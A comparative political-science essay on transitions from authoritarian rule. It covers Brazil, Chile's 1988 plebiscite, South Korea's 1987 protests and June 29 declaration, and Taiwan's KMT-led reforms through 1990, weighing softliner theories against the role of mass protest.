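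Scholars who emphasize society's role look at what happened afterward. In *State and Opposition in Military Brazil*, Alves draws on more than a hundred interviews with leading figures in the government, army, business, Church and unions. She describes rulers who repeatedly had to adjust their plans to a determined opposition. According to Bunker, Sebastião Velasco e Cruz and Carlos Estevam Martins similarly argue that the opening after 1974 owed as much to the opposition's learning the new rules as to the regime's intentions.

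The gap between plan and outcome supports this view. Geisel's circle had imagined decades of indirect elections that the regime would always win, but the regime lost the presidency at the first election after he left office. In *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, Mainwaring (1989) draws on Stepan's work to give one reason such plans go wrong, which is that alliances with civilians can protect softliners from a coup but also give those civilians more influence. In Brazil, the press freedom that allowed newspapers to report Herzog's death also allowed them to report rallies against the government.

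Even with outside allies, Geisel did not gain full control of the security services. He stopped Frota and reined in the São Paulo interrogators, but the Riocentro bombers went unpunished. Stepan and Fitzpatrick found in July 1985 that the SNI remained intact under the new civilian government, with military officers in all its top posts.

Pitts thinks that both sides of this debate neglect the civilian politicians. He points out that the regime survived student demonstrations, strikes and complaints from businessmen until its own allies in Congress abandoned it. His account explains the timing of the regime's end better than the other two, but those allies were responding to voters as well as to the generals' insults, since members of the lower house faced re-election in 1986 and had seen the crowds demanding direct presidential elections.

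## Chile: the 1988 plebiscite and the junta's refusal to overturn it

Chile's ruler, General Augusto Pinochet, was much less free to change the electoral rules than Brazil's generals, who rewrote theirs before almost every vote. On October 5, 1988, Chileans voted against keeping him as president in a plebiscite that his own constitution had scheduled eight years earlier. That night the other commanders refused to help him overturn the result.

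The heads of the army, navy, air force and Carabineros (the national police) had overthrown President Salvador Allende in September 1973 and formed a junta. They planned to rotate its presidency, but Pinochet, the army commander, kept it. By the end of 1974 he held the title of president of the republic. The junta acted as the legislature and could pass laws only by unanimous vote.

### Why Pinochet agreed to a vote

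Pinochet wanted Chileans to see him as a legitimate president, and Chilean presidents served fixed terms under a constitution. Valenzuela (1997) argues in *La Constitución de 1980 y el Inicio de la Redemocratización en Chile* that this ambition eventually led to his downfall. In 1979 an advisory council under former president Jorge Alessandri proposed a five-year transition that would end in free elections. Pinochet rejected the idea and apparently wanted sixteen more years. His advisers warned that such a long term would look very bad at home and abroad, so they divided it into two eight-year terms with a plebiscite in between.

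Before the first term ended, the four commanders would unanimously choose a single candidate, and Chileans would vote yes or no. If the commanders deadlocked, the National Security Council, which Pinochet chaired, would choose. If the candidate lost, the government would have to hold competitive elections about a year later.

Pinochet had little reason to fear this. He had claimed victory in a 1978 plebiscite on his leadership and in the 1980 plebiscite on the constitution, both held without an electoral register. In 1988 the economy was growing, inflation was low, and the government's polls predicted he would win. Treisman counts him among the rulers who overestimated their popularity, called a vote and lost. The mistake dates mostly from 1980, though, because by 1988 Pinochet could choose the date of the vote but not lawfully cancel it.

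The other commanders were not enthusiastic about Pinochet's candidacy. Fernando Matthei, the air force chief, said in a 1991 television interview that he would have preferred another candidate. He had accepted Pinochet because refusing would have endangered the unity of the armed forces.

### How the commanders' rules bound Pinochet

In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Barros argues that a dictatorship can bind itself with rules when several people share absolute power. This is an exception to the argument, made by political theorists since Hobbes and Bodin, that a dictator cannot bind himself because whoever can make a rule can also repeal it. Chile's armed services had always been independent of one another, and soon after the coup their chiefs demanded rules to keep any one of them from dominating the rest. The junta could pass laws only unanimously, so Pinochet could not repeal a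 rule that protected the other chiefs unless they agreed.

According to Barros, Pinochet later tried to take over lawmaking as well, but the navy and air force chiefs stopped him. The 1980 constitution was a compromise that left the junta's powers intact but placed new limits on it. The junta could no longer amend the constitution without voters' approval, and a new Constitutional Tribunal, whose decisions were final, had to review the laws implementing the constitution, including those on elections.

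The Tribunal made its most important decision when it reviewed the junta's bill to create an electoral court. The justice minister, Hugo Rosende, argued that the new electoral laws should apply only after the plebiscite, which would have let the government run the vote much as it had in 1980. On September 24, 1985 (Cruz-Coke Ossa, *La sentencia del Tribunal Constitucional de 24 de septiembre de 1985*), the Tribunal ruled that the electoral court must supervise the plebiscite too. The junta complied and published the *Ley Orgánica Constitucional sobre el Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones* (Junta de Gobierno de Chile, 1985) that November. Because of the ruling, the plebiscite had a proper electoral register, party representatives at the polling stations and free television time for the opposition.

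Cea, in *Una tesis por la justicia constitucional*, gives the Tribunal much of the credit for Chile's return to democracy, but he was serving on it when he wrote. The ruling still left the government in charge of the date, the first count and most television broadcasting. The government could also have closed the register before many opponents had signed up.

But defying the Tribunal would have been awkward. When protesters demanded his resignation after 1983, Pinochet had responded by making defense of the constitution one of the armed forces' main missions.

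Barros's evidence is unusually good because he read the verbatim minutes of the junta's meetings, which a retired officer lent him. Earlier scholars had to infer how the junta worked from decrees, public statements and rumors.

Valenzuela, by contrast, describes an extraordinarily personal regime. The best evidence for his view is that in 1978 Pinochet removed Matthei's predecessor, Gustavo Leigh, who had opposed that year's plebiscite. If Pinochet could dismiss one member of the junta, he could presumably frighten the others into unanimity. But the other commanders still had their veto after 1980, which is hard to explain if Pinochet was as dominant as Valenzuela suggests.

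### From protests to voter registration

In 1982 and 1983 Chile's output fell by about 15 percent. On May 11, 1983, the opposition began a long series of protests to force Pinochet out. Some leaders of the moderate right later signed a National Accord with opposition moderates, but Pinochet refused to negotiate over his timetable. The protests did not openly split the junta.

In late 1986 the opposition, with Patricio Aylwin of the Christian Democrats taking the lead, began to consider beating Pinochet at his own plebiscite. Taking part meant working within a constitution they had denounced as illegitimate. They first asked for a competitive presidential election, which the government refused. In February 1988 fourteen parties formed a coalition to campaign for a No vote, including Christian Democrats and Socialists, who had been bitter opponents under Allende.

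The military had burned the old electoral rolls after the coup. Registration was voluntary, and many opponents were reluctant to sign up. Kornbluh (2013), in *Oscars*, describes a registration drive that began well before the campaign, with a 194-page manual prepared by American consultants. The US-based National Democratic Institute provided about $1.6 million for the drive, polling, media advice and a parallel vote count. The US ambassador, Harry Barnes, pressed the government not to hold the plebiscite until most adults had registered.

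According to *Marco juridico-politico del plebiscito de 1988*, 6.5 million people had registered to vote by June 30, 1988. The final number was about 7.4 million, or around 90 percent of the voting-age population.

The opposition ran its parallel count because government officials would add up the first regional and national totals and could announce false ones even if the voting was honest. It placed representatives at the country's 22,278 polling tables to record each result. They sent the figures by fax to one main computing center and two backups, and volunteers were ready to add them up by hand if the power or telephones failed. To make a false national total credible, the government would have had to falsify results that opposition representatives had already written down.

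### The television campaign

In the month before the vote, each side had 15 minutes of free television time a night. The opposition's program aired at 11 p.m., and the government could also advertise on television for the rest of the day.

In *Can television bring down a dictator?*, González and Prem (2018) combined national surveys from before the vote with official electoral data and found that exposure to television increased votes for the opposition. The effect was large compared with similar estimates from democracies. In a working-paper version, they also report that firms linked to Pinochet lost stock market value after the broadcasts began, evidently because investors thought the campaign could hurt him.

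Boas used matching to analyze a survey taken after the vote, comparing people who were similar except in what they watched. The opposition's advertisements made viewers more likely to vote No, while the government's had no discernible effect. Some respondents may have misreported their vote once they knew who had won, but the two studies used different data and their results agree.

They do not show that television decided the result. The No side won by 848,469 votes, so reversing the result would have required about 424,000 voters, or 6 percent of those who cast valid votes, to switch sides. Almost everyone on the rolls voted, so the broadcasts could have had an effect that large only by changing minds or encouraging people to register.

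### The night of October 5

American intelligence had been reporting for months that part of the army would not accept defeat. In May the CIA wrote that officers feared a civilian government would help the United States investigate the assassination of Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean foreign minister, and other abuses. Schmitter expected such fear of prosecution to turn those responsible for repression into hardliners.

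Days before the vote, Barnes told Washington that Pinochet would resort to fraud if the race was close and to violence if he was clearly losing. On October 4 the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Pinochet's supporters planned to stage disorder, declare an emergency and suspend the vote. The National Security Archive (2018), which published the cables, adds that a Chilean general, Jorge Zincke, indirectly warned election monitors. US officials then told the junta, the army, several ministries and Pinochet himself that such a plan would badly damage relations with the United States. The cables are good evidence that insiders were reporting a plot, but weaker evidence of what Pinochet had ordered.

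On the night of the plebiscite, the government announced an early lead for Yes and then stopped releasing results. At about nine o'clock Genaro Arriagada, who ran the No campaign, published the opposition's partial count, although he had promised to wait until it covered half a million votes. After midnight, as Matthei arrived at the presidential palace, he told a reporter that No seemed to have won, and his remark was soon broadcast across Chile. The government conceded after two in the morning.

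The reason the government delayed releasing the results is less certain. A military informant told the CIA that officials meant to bring Yes supporters into the streets to celebrate, provoke clashes with the opposition and then call in the army. He said the plan failed because the Carabineros refused an order to lift their cordon in the capital. The embassy had independently noticed the delay, but the rest of the account comes from this informant alone.

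The meeting inside the palace began at 1:05. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite* (1988), Pinochet was furious and demanded extraordinary powers. He had a document ready for the commanders to sign and spoke of having the armed forces seize the capital. The interior minister argued that 43 percent of the vote was a victory. Matthei refused twice, telling Pinochet that he had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. General Rodolfo Stange of the Carabineros and General Humberto Gordon also refused. The report does not include a response from Admiral José Merino, the head of the navy.

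Gordon's refusal is the most surprising, because he was the army's member of the junta and Pinochet could replace him at any time. The DIA labeled the report "not finally evaluated intelligence". Parts of it seem to come from Matthei or someone he had talked to, and it portrays him very favorably.

Chilean journalists published another version that November, which they said came from firsthand testimony. In their account, the document would have given Pinochet command of all the armed forces before he negotiated with the opposition, but the commanders refused to sign anything and told him to follow the constitution. Valenzuela relies on this version but warns that it may not fully match what the men said in Pinochet's office.

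In both accounts, Pinochet asked for special powers and his colleagues refused. The accounts may rely on the same few participants, but he later accepted the defeat, which is consistent with them. It is less clear whether he intended a coup that night or wanted a stronger bargaining position.

### What the independent count gave the commanders

The Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones' *Sentencia Plebiscito 1988* (1988) gives the official result as 3,967,579 votes for No and 3,119,110 for Yes. That gave No 56 percent of valid votes, or 54.7 percent if blank and spoiled ballots are included. No won in 11 of the 13 regions, though its margin in Aysén, in the far south, was seven votes.

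The commanders did not have these figures when they met. The DIA reported that early in the evening the government had cut them off from the official results, which came in over the army's network, so they had to follow the opposition's count. That count let Matthei challenge Pinochet with a specific result, which the electoral court could later check against the records of every polling table, rather than on suspicion alone. The fraud that Barnes expected in a close race would also have been much harder to hide when the gap was more than 800,000 votes.

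The count was also public, so each commander knew that the others had seen it. In Casper and Tyson's model, large protests give members of an elite this kind of shared information. In Chile the opposition supplied it while asking its supporters to stay at home. Matthei then committed himself before the meeting with his remark to the reporter, which the DIA described as a deliberate attempt to limit Pinochet's options. Before the vote, Matthei had discussed the danger with Stange only in general terms, and neither had raised it with Merino.

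The commanders also had fairly little to lose by accepting defeat. Under the constitution, Pinochet would remain president until March 1990 and could command the army until 1997, and the next president could not dismiss the service chiefs. A coup would have risked a fight within the armed forces and given Pinochet power over every service, which the other chiefs had resisted since the 1970s.

The dissenting commanders were softliners only in a limited sense. They had governed a harsh dictatorship for years, and there is no sign that they sought allies in the opposition before the vote. But according to Valenzuela, they seem to have wanted a credible plebiscite because they cared about the regime's legitimacy. After the opposition won, they used the result against their own president.

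### The constitutional reforms of 1989

The plebiscite also gave the regime a reason to amend its constitution. An eight-year presidency with broad powers had suited Pinochet, but now an opposition politician was likely to get it, so the government hoped to cut the next term to four years. But any amendment needed the voters' approval, and they would probably reject one that the opposition opposed.

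The moderate right, whose main party was Renovación Nacional (RN), worried about flaws in the procedure for amending the constitution. An amendment needed three-fifths or two-thirds of the votes in each house of Congress, depending on the subject. But once Congress had approved it, the president could rewrite it and pass his own version with a simple majority. RN would therefore have had to oppose every amendment, however popular, or risk losing control of the final text.

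Some on the left of the opposition coalition, now called the Concertación, wanted to exploit these flaws after taking office, but Aylwin and others feared that this would push the moderate right toward the hardliners and give the army an excuse to intervene.

The Concertación and RN opened formal talks in April 1989, and the new interior minister, Carlos Cáceres, negotiated with each separately. On April 26 Cáceres resigned because Pinochet and his hardline advisers had rejected terms he had accepted. Other ministers threatened to follow. The commanders met again and insisted that Pinochet reach an agreement, so Pinochet kept Cáceres and let him finish the deal.

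The government got the four-year term and the right to write a law on military careers before it left. The right also got a higher threshold for presidential rewrites of amendments. In return, the Concertación obtained these changes:

- The constitution no longer banned parties for advocating class struggle, so the Communist Party could become legal.
- The number of elected senators rose from 26 to 38, which reduced the share of seats held by the nine appointed senators from 26 to 19 percent.
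- The National Security Council gained an eighth voting member, a civilian, so the four commanders no longer had a majority. The council also lost its broad power to challenge any public authority.
- Future amendments no longer needed the approval of a second, newly elected Congress.

The Concertación said openly that the package did not make the constitution fully democratic. The coalition had failed to abolish the appointed senators or to get a say in the law on the armed forces. Even so, both sides campaigned for the package, and voters approved it by a huge majority on July 30, 1989 (date from Pinochet Elorza, 2020, *Eficacia de la elevacion a rango constitucional de los tratados internacionales*). The right could now say that Chileans had freely endorsed the 1980 constitution, while the Concertación had made it easier to amend. Aylwin won the presidential election that December.

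## South Korea: mass protest and the declaration of June 29, 1987

South Korea's president, Chun Doo-hwan, had a fixed date for leaving office, as Pinochet did, but he planned to hand power to another former general, Roh Tae-woo, through an electoral college rather than let voters choose his successor. In June 1987, after nearly three weeks of nationwide protest, Roh publicly accepted a direct election. The case is difficult for the softliner theory because it isn't clear that the regime had any softliners.

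### Chun's regime and its deadline

General Park Chung-hee took power in a coup in 1961, won several elections as a civilian and then abolished direct presidential elections in 1972. By October 1979 he faced strikes, student protests and American displeasure. According to Adesnik and Kim's *If At First You Don't Succeed*, his regime split between hardliners who wanted to use force and softliners who wanted some compromise, and his intelligence chief then killed him. A provisional government promised free elections. That December Chun Doo-hwan, who ran the military's Defense Security Command, arrested the army chief of staff and took control of the army.

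In May 1980 Chun extended martial law to the whole country. When students in the southwestern city of Gwangju protested, paratroopers attacked them. Residents formed a militia and held the city until the army retook it on May 27. New Lines Magazine's *How Memories of Struggle Spurred the Defense of South Korea's Democracy* puts the deaths at around 200. Chun became president that August, and a new constitution limited him to one seven-year term, ending in February 1988.

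The sociologist Gi-Wook Shin, interviewed in Stanford FSI's *Gi-Wook Shin on Gwangju and South Korea's Democracy*, says the Gwangju massacre made it almost impossible to justify autocratic rule beyond Chun's term. Student activists also learned from it that they needed allies among ordinary citizens.

Chun began a limited liberalization in late 1983. He took the police off university campuses and let some banned politicians return. In the 1985 legislative election, a new party backed by the two best-known opposition leaders, Kim Young-sam and Kim Dae-jung, became the largest opposition force. It demanded a directly elected president. The government instead proposed that the legislature choose a prime minister to lead the country (Plunk 1987, *Confronting Political Change in South Korea*). Chun's Democratic Justice Party had reason to prefer this, since the electoral rules gave it a much larger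 share of seats than of votes.

### From a death in custody to the June protests

In January 1987 police interrogators tortured a student named Park Jong-chul to death. The police at first said he had collapsed when an officer banged on a desk. In May Catholic priests revealed that the police had also hidden the involvement of several officers.

On April 13, between these two events, Chun suspended what he called a "wasteful debate" over the constitution until after his successor took office. Country Studies' *The Demise of the Chun Regime* describes the public reaction as universal outrage. The suspension meant that the existing electoral college would choose the next president. Its members met in a gymnasium and voted almost unanimously for the ruler's chosen candidate.

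Some opposition politicians had been willing to consider a parliamentary system in exchange for other reforms. The two Kims rejected such a deal and led their followers out of the party that April. Chun's announcement left the remaining moderates with nothing to negotiate. Opposition politicians joined students, churches and dissident groups in a national coalition for direct elections.

On June 9 police fired a tear gas canister that struck Lee Han-yeol, a student at Yonsei University in Seoul, in the back of the head. He died on July 5. On June 10 the ruling party nominated Roh for president, and the coalition held protests across the country. Office workers in their thirties joined the students in central Seoul. According to Gwangju News' *The 1987 June Democratic Struggle*, protests then averaged more than 100 a day and drew four to five million people in all, though this total probably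 counts many people more than once.

Thomas Dunlop, the US embassy's political counselor, had seen student riots every spring, and the students usually lost public sympathy within days because shopkeepers wanted to reopen. In 1987 the protests lasted longer and spread to more cities. Other citizens could easily support the demand for direct presidential elections, since Koreans had elected their president directly as recently as 1971. *Seeds of Mobilization* (Cho 2024) traces the movement's strength partly to the dictatorship, whose industrial zones and growing universities had brought workers and students together in large numbers.

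### Why Chun did not send in the army

Chun came close to using troops. Insoo Kim's *Intra-Military Divisions and Democratization in South Korea* (2013) says that Chun ordered the military to prepare for martial law. The most detailed account of what followed is Dunlop's 1996 interview, which appears in ADST's *Avoiding Martial Law in South Korea 1987* (2013), part of an oral history collection of American diplomats.

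On June 18 Chun's officials refused to let Ambassador James Lilley deliver a letter from President Reagan in person, then offered him an appointment the next day. That night the police chief in Pusan, the country's second city, told the American consul that his men were too tired to go on and that he had asked Seoul for soldiers. Dunlop believed that Chun decided on martial law late that night or early the next morning. Around noon on June 19 the radio announced that the prime minister would address the nation at midnight. Lilley saw Chun alone that afternoon and warned him that martial law would be a disaster for South Korea and its alliance with the United States. By early evening the government had canceled the speech.

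Dunlop later learned that some of Chun's top military leaders had given Chun the same advice as the Americans, and his best guess was that the combined pressure became too much. He did not think American pressure was decisive, though the sequence of events makes it look that way. He also admitted that the embassy had no good intelligence on Chun's thinking at the time.

An archive list, the Reagan Library's *Korea (07/28/1987-07/29/1987)*, confirms that Reagan's letter existed. It records a two-page letter to Chun dated June 18 and a four-page letter from Chun dated July 2. Dunlop remembered Reagan's letter as strongly worded, but the passages quoted in Asia Times' *Korea's Tiananmen* (2019) are gentler, linking the American commitment to sound democratic institutions and long-term stability.

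Chun had some reason to discount American warnings, because Reagan had welcomed him to the White House less than a year after Gwangju. But in a speech in February 1987, Assistant Secretary of State Gaston Sigur praised Chun for promising to retire and made clear that the United States expected a democratically elected successor.

The approaching Olympics made the threat more concrete. Seoul was due to host the 1988 summer games, and Lynn Turk, another American diplomat there, told Asia Times that the US government was hinting that Los Angeles could hold them again. But continued rioting endangered the games as much as a massacre would have, so the Olympics gave Chun a reason to end the crisis quickly, though not necessarily by conceding.

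The commanders' doubts are harder to document. Turk said that after Gwangju the army had told Chun it would not repeat such violence against its own citizens, and that the special forces did not want to do crowd control again. The heads of the Defense Security Command and the Special Forces Command argued against using troops, and Roh knew of their reluctance when he prepared his declaration.

Insoo Kim examined the careers of 2,666 graduates of the Korean Military Academy and found that promotions favored the Hana faction, a small network of officers who also filled the army's leadership. Other graduates increasingly resented serving under them. Kim concludes that this weakened the army's cohesion and with it the regime's ability to block democracy. His data are good evidence of resentment, but they do not show that resentful officers would have refused orders in June 1987. The reluctance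 at the top also needs another explanation, since Chun had used the Defense Security Command to take power and is unlikely to have entrusted it to an officer he had passed over.

Turk considered the size of the demonstrations decisive. The regime had built a huge riot police force, partly from draftees, so that it would not need the army. The crowds overwhelmed the police in Seoul. The government sent reinforcements from other cities, leaving those cities exposed, and the crowds overwhelmed the reinforcements too. Chun then judged it too risky to use army units made up of draftees.

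This is probably the best explanation. The army could surround a single rebellious city in 1980, but in 1987 it would have had to occupy many at once, and its commanders knew what that might involve. Turk's view is also more credible because an American diplomat might be expected to exaggerate his own government's influence. In Przeworski's liberalization game, the protests had raised *r*, the risk that repression would fail, and the Olympics and the American alliance had made even successful repression less attractive.

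### The declaration and its authors

On June 29 Roh announced eight proposals on television. The main ones, as The New Republic's *Seoul Searching* listed them, were these:

- direct election of the next president
- the release of political prisoners and the restoration of Kim Dae-jung's political rights
- freedom of the press and respect for human rights
- autonomy for local governments and universities

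Roh said that he would give up his candidacy and his party post if the government refused. Chun endorsed the whole program two days later.

Chun and Roh later gave contradictory accounts of who first accepted direct elections, as *The Constitutional History Evaluation on 'June 29 Declaration'* (2021) notes. Roh presented the decision as his own. If he did act on his own, he was a softliner who forced a hardliner to give way by appealing to the public. Chun said that he told a reluctant Roh in mid-June to accept direct elections, and that they arranged for Roh to take the credit.

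Chun and Roh each wanted the credit, so neither is a reliable witness. Chun endorsed the declaration quickly and completely, and Roh went unpunished and remained the candidate, which suggests that they had agreed beforehand. But Chun's account omits how close he came to imposing martial law. If he told Roh in mid-June to concede, he was preparing for both concession and martial law in the same week. The two men most likely staged the declaration together, which made Roh look independent of an unpopular president just as he needed votes.

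### A gamble the ruling camp could win

Negotiators from the main parties agreed within about a month on a new constitution, which limited presidents to a single five-year term. Turnout in the October 27 referendum was 78.2 percent, according to the National Election Commission's museum page on the sixth national referendum, and about 93 percent of voters approved the constitution. It did not require a runoff, so a candidate could become president with far less than half the vote.

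Turk recalled that Chun and Roh were fairly certain the two Kims would not unite behind one candidate. The declaration made a split easier by restoring Kim Dae-jung's rights, which met one of the opposition's main demands but also allowed a second major opposition candidate to run. *The Constitutional History Evaluation* treats the declaration as both an unavoidable retreat and a way to survive by dividing the democratic movement.

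Invented numbers show how these considerations combined. Suppose the ruling camp valued winning a direct election at 4, a successful crackdown at 3, losing the election at 1 and a failed crackdown at 0. If *w* is its chance of winning the election and *r* is the chance that a crackdown fails, conceding is worth 1 + 3*w* and a crackdown is worth 3 − 3*r*, so conceding is better whenever *w* + *r* is more than two-thirds. With *r* at 0.1, the regime should concede only if its chance of winning is above 57 percent. With *r* at 0.5, 17 percent is enough. The protests raised *r*, which lowered the chance of winning the regime needed, and the rivalry between the Kims made its actual chance fairly good.

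In December Roh won with about 37 percent of the vote, against 28 percent for Kim Young-sam and 27 percent for Kim Dae-jung. If only one Kim had run, he would have beaten Roh unless about a sixth of the two Kims' combined voters had switched to Roh. That many might have switched, because each Kim drew much of his support from his home region and Kim Dae-jung alarmed many conservatives. Still, the division probably decided the election. Roh's party needed a divided opposition more than Taiwan's stronger ruling party would. Roh also ran during an economic boom, with growth above 10 percent a year, and O'Donnell and Schmitter thought softliners would do best to open the regime in such good times.

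The ruling camp may have been unwilling to rely on votes alone. The South China Morning Post obtained declassified CIA files reporting that the camp had prepared to rig the election, including by tampering with ballots. Roh's closest aide, Park Chul-un, denied that anyone had planned or committed fraud. Evidence of preparations makes the regime's acceptance of democracy look more conditional than the declaration suggested, although it does not show that fraud changed the result.

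The opposition made few written concessions. Its leaders accepted that Chun would serve out his term, and Kim Dae-jung, whom Chun's regime had sentenced to death, said during the campaign that he would not seek to prosecute those responsible for Gwangju. Officers could also expect any government facing North Korea to need a strong army.

Chun had counted on Roh and a planned "council of elders" to protect him and preserve his influence. But the ruling party lost its legislative majority in April 1988. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Chun* (1988) that by November he had publicly apologized for his government's crimes and retreated to the countryside. Courts convicted both former presidents in 1996, though they later received pardons.

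### Protest without a visible split

Sunhyuk Kim (2000), in *Korean Democratization and Civil Society*, disputes the rival interpretation that June 29 was a compromise between softliners who thought democracy unavoidable and hardliners who did not. He calls a real split "extremely dubious" because Chun's influence remained strong and no visible softliner challenged him. He also argues that the last event before the transition was not its cause, and that this interpretation leaves out the hundreds of rallies and petition campaigns of 1986 and 1987. A Virginia Tech thesis, *Democratization in South Korea during 1979-1987*, also finds no significant division in the regime. It credits coordination between social movements and the moderate opposition party, with the United States as mediator.

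The best evidence for a split is that generals advised Chun against martial law. But they did so in private, and he took their advice. There is no sign that they sought allies in the opposition, the step Przeworski considered critical. Roh did appeal to the public, but probably with Chun's approval.

The order of events also suggests that protest caused the regime's concession. In April the regime refused even to discuss the constitution. Eleven weeks later, after the largest demonstrations of Chun's presidency, it accepted its opponents' central demand. Any disagreement over martial law was about how to respond to those demonstrations, so protest caused whatever split there was.

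South Korea still falls just short of the clearest counterexample to O'Donnell and Schmitter, which would be a transition from a united regime that was able and willing to shoot. By June 19 Chun could not be sure that his army was able or willing to do so. But the crowds had done much to create that doubt, and a theory that begins with divided rulers leaves out their role. The events of 1979 are also awkward for the theory, because the regime split openly and the result was another dictatorship.

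Unlike in 1987, no mass movement forced the liberalization of 1983. Chun seems to have thought he could safely relax controls, and he underestimated what students and opposition politicians would do with the freedom. This explanation fits Przeworski's account of miscalculation and doesn't require a faction of softliners.

### Martial law in December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. Soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but enough lawmakers got inside to vote unanimously for repeal just after 1 a.m., according to *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. Crowds gathered outside, many soldiers carried out their orders slowly, and none fired on the protesters. Yoon backed down at about 4:30 a.m. An opposition leader later said that memories of Gwangju had guided the country through the crisis.

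The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for offenses that included bypassing the cabinet and using presidential guards to resist arrest (Kim Tong-hyung, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). Yoon was also appealing a life sentence for rebellion and was still on trial in other cases.

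## Taiwan: democratization led by the ruling party, 1986 to 2000

Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang (KMT), or Nationalist Party, began to liberalize in 1986 under much lighter pressure than South Korea's rulers, who gave way after crowds had overwhelmed their police. The KMT did not lose the presidency until 2000. Political scientists therefore often cite Taiwan as a regime that democratized because it was strong. But there is also a good case for the softliner theory, because in 1990 a president who was weak inside the KMT used students and the opposition against the party's conservatives.

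### One-party rule with local elections

The KMT government fled to Taiwan in 1949 after losing China's civil war to the communists. Chiang Kai-shek led the regime until he died in 1975, and his son Chiang Ching-kuo led it until 1988. *Democratizing Transition in Taiwan* (Chou and Nathan 1987) explains that the KMT had organized itself on Leninist lines in the 1920s, with a central committee, political commissars in the army and control over state appointments. But its ideology promised eventual constitutional democracy, so it had to present its restrictions as temporary. The main ones were martial law and the "Temporary Provisions" of 1948, which freed the president from many constitutional limits while the communist rebellion lasted.

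Because the KMT claimed to govern all of China, legislators elected on the mainland in the 1940s kept their seats indefinitely. In the autumn of 1986, voters in Taiwan had elected only 74 of the 323 members of the Legislative Yuan, the parliament, and 91 of the 990 members of the National Assembly, which chose the president and amended the constitution. Mainlanders made up about 15 percent of the population but dominated the party's leadership.

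Local politics was more competitive. Taiwan had held local elections since 1950, and voters had chosen the provincial assembly directly since 1954. To win, the KMT built local machines and recruited Taiwanese, who made up about 70 percent of its members by 1986. The party usually won about 70 percent of the vote, helped by vote buying and its control of the media. Its leaders thus had much better evidence of their popularity than Pinochet did.

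### After the Kaohsiung arrests

Opposition politicians, known as the *tangwai* ("outside the party"), won four posts as mayor or county magistrate in 1977. On December 10, 1979, a demonstration in the southern city of Kaohsiung ended in a violent clash with police. The government arrested more than 60 people, and eight received severe sentences.

The arrests hurt the radicals but made martyrs of them. In the 1986 elections, the wife of a Kaohsiung prisoner won more votes than any other candidate on the island. The government also found that winning libel suits against opposition magazines gave the defendants publicity. It tried to suppress the radicals while bringing more Taiwanese into high office and loosening controls on elections and the press.

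Chiang had other reasons to change course by 1986. He was 76 and diabetic, and no senior colleague seemed able to hold the party, army and security services together after him. His military intelligence chief had ordered the 1984 murder of Henry Liu, a Chinese American writer, and a banking scandal had forced two ministers out of office.

### Chiang tolerates an illegal party

In March 1986 Chiang told the KMT's Central Committee that it was time to move toward constitutional democracy. Hardliners, mainly in the party's ideological, military and security branches, feared that ending martial law would help communist subversion or the Taiwan independence movement. Chiang put both conservatives and liberals on a twelve-man task force to propose reforms.

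In May his officials opened talks with the *tangwai*. According to Chou and Nathan's informants, Chiang wanted to let the *tangwai*'s policy association register and act as a party in all but name, and in return hoped to delay the formation of a real opposition party until after the December elections. The talks broke down when some *tangwai* politicians objected to registering under a law that the KMT did not have to follow.

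On September 28 the *tangwai* met at Taipei's Grand Hotel to settle its list of candidates. Moderates suggested a committee to prepare for a new party. Others wanted to found it immediately, arguing that the government was least likely to arrest people running for office. That day 132 people signed the declaration founding the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). The organizers had drawn up three tiers of substitutes in case of arrests, according to the Asia Pacific Forum.

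Many KMT conservatives wanted arrests. Chiang called the DPP illegal but left it alone, and sped up work on a law that would legalize it. DPP leaders privately assured him that they respected the constitution and opposed both communism and independence, but they would not say so as plainly in public. On October 7 he told the chairman of the Washington Post that martial law would end, and a week later he got the KMT's Standing Committee to agree.

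In December the DPP won 22 percent of the vote for the Legislative Yuan but only 12 seats. Chiang had taken little immediate risk, since even an opposition landslide would have left the KMT with a large majority. When martial law ended in July 1987, the regime had liberalized but not yet democratized, and the Lowy Institute notes that a new National Security Act kept many martial-law powers.

### Lee Teng-hui against the conservatives

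Chiang died on January 13, 1988, and Vice President Lee Teng-hui became the first Taiwanese-born president. He did not automatically become chair of the KMT. James Soong, then a deputy secretary-general of the party, recalls in *The Inside Story of Taiwan's Quiet Revolution* (2022) a proposal to rotate the post weekly among members of the Standing Committee. He takes credit for securing Lee's appointment as acting chair. Soong is not a neutral witness, but other accounts agree that Lee was weak. Ogasawara writes in *Constitutional Reform and Democratization in Taiwan* that Lee's only real base of support at first was that Chiang had chosen him.

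The conservatives, later known as the Nonmainstream faction, challenged Lee Teng-hui in February 1990, when the KMT's leadership met to nominate a president. They included Premier Lee Huan, the defense minister Hau Pei-tsun and Lin Yang-kang, who headed the judicial branch. They asked for a secret ballot in the name of party democracy. Lee Teng-hui's supporters wanted a standing vote, which would make it risky to desert him, and they prevailed. The conservatives then looked for another candidate to put before the National Assembly, but their effort collapsed.

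The Assembly had angered the public by trying to expand its own powers. On March 16 students began a sit-in at the Chiang Kai-shek Memorial in Taipei, the start of the Wild Lily movement. Nearly 6,000 students took part at its peak, according to Sound Traces' *Wild Lily Student Movement*. They demanded a new National Assembly, an end to the Temporary Provisions, a national conference on reform and a timetable for carrying it out. The Diplomat's *The Lasting Legacy of Taiwan's 1990 Wild Lily Movement* (2025) points out that Lee had legal authority to repress the students.

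Instead, Lee promised the conference. On March 21 the Assembly elected him unopposed, and that evening he met 53 of the students, who soon left the square. The timing suited him because he no longer needed votes from the Assembly, which the students wanted to dissolve. He could also now present reform as a public demand, which made it harder for conservatives to dismiss it as a bid for personal power.

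Lee needed a way around the Assembly because only it could amend the constitution. An amendment required three-quarters of the votes at a session that at least two-thirds of the members attended. Senior members who had never faced voters in Taiwan held 88 percent of the seats, according to Taiwan Today (1990). As in Franco's Cortes, reform therefore needed votes from members who stood to lose their seats. Even if every other member voted for an amendment, it would need the support of at least 43 percent of the senior members, and 72 percent if everyone attended.

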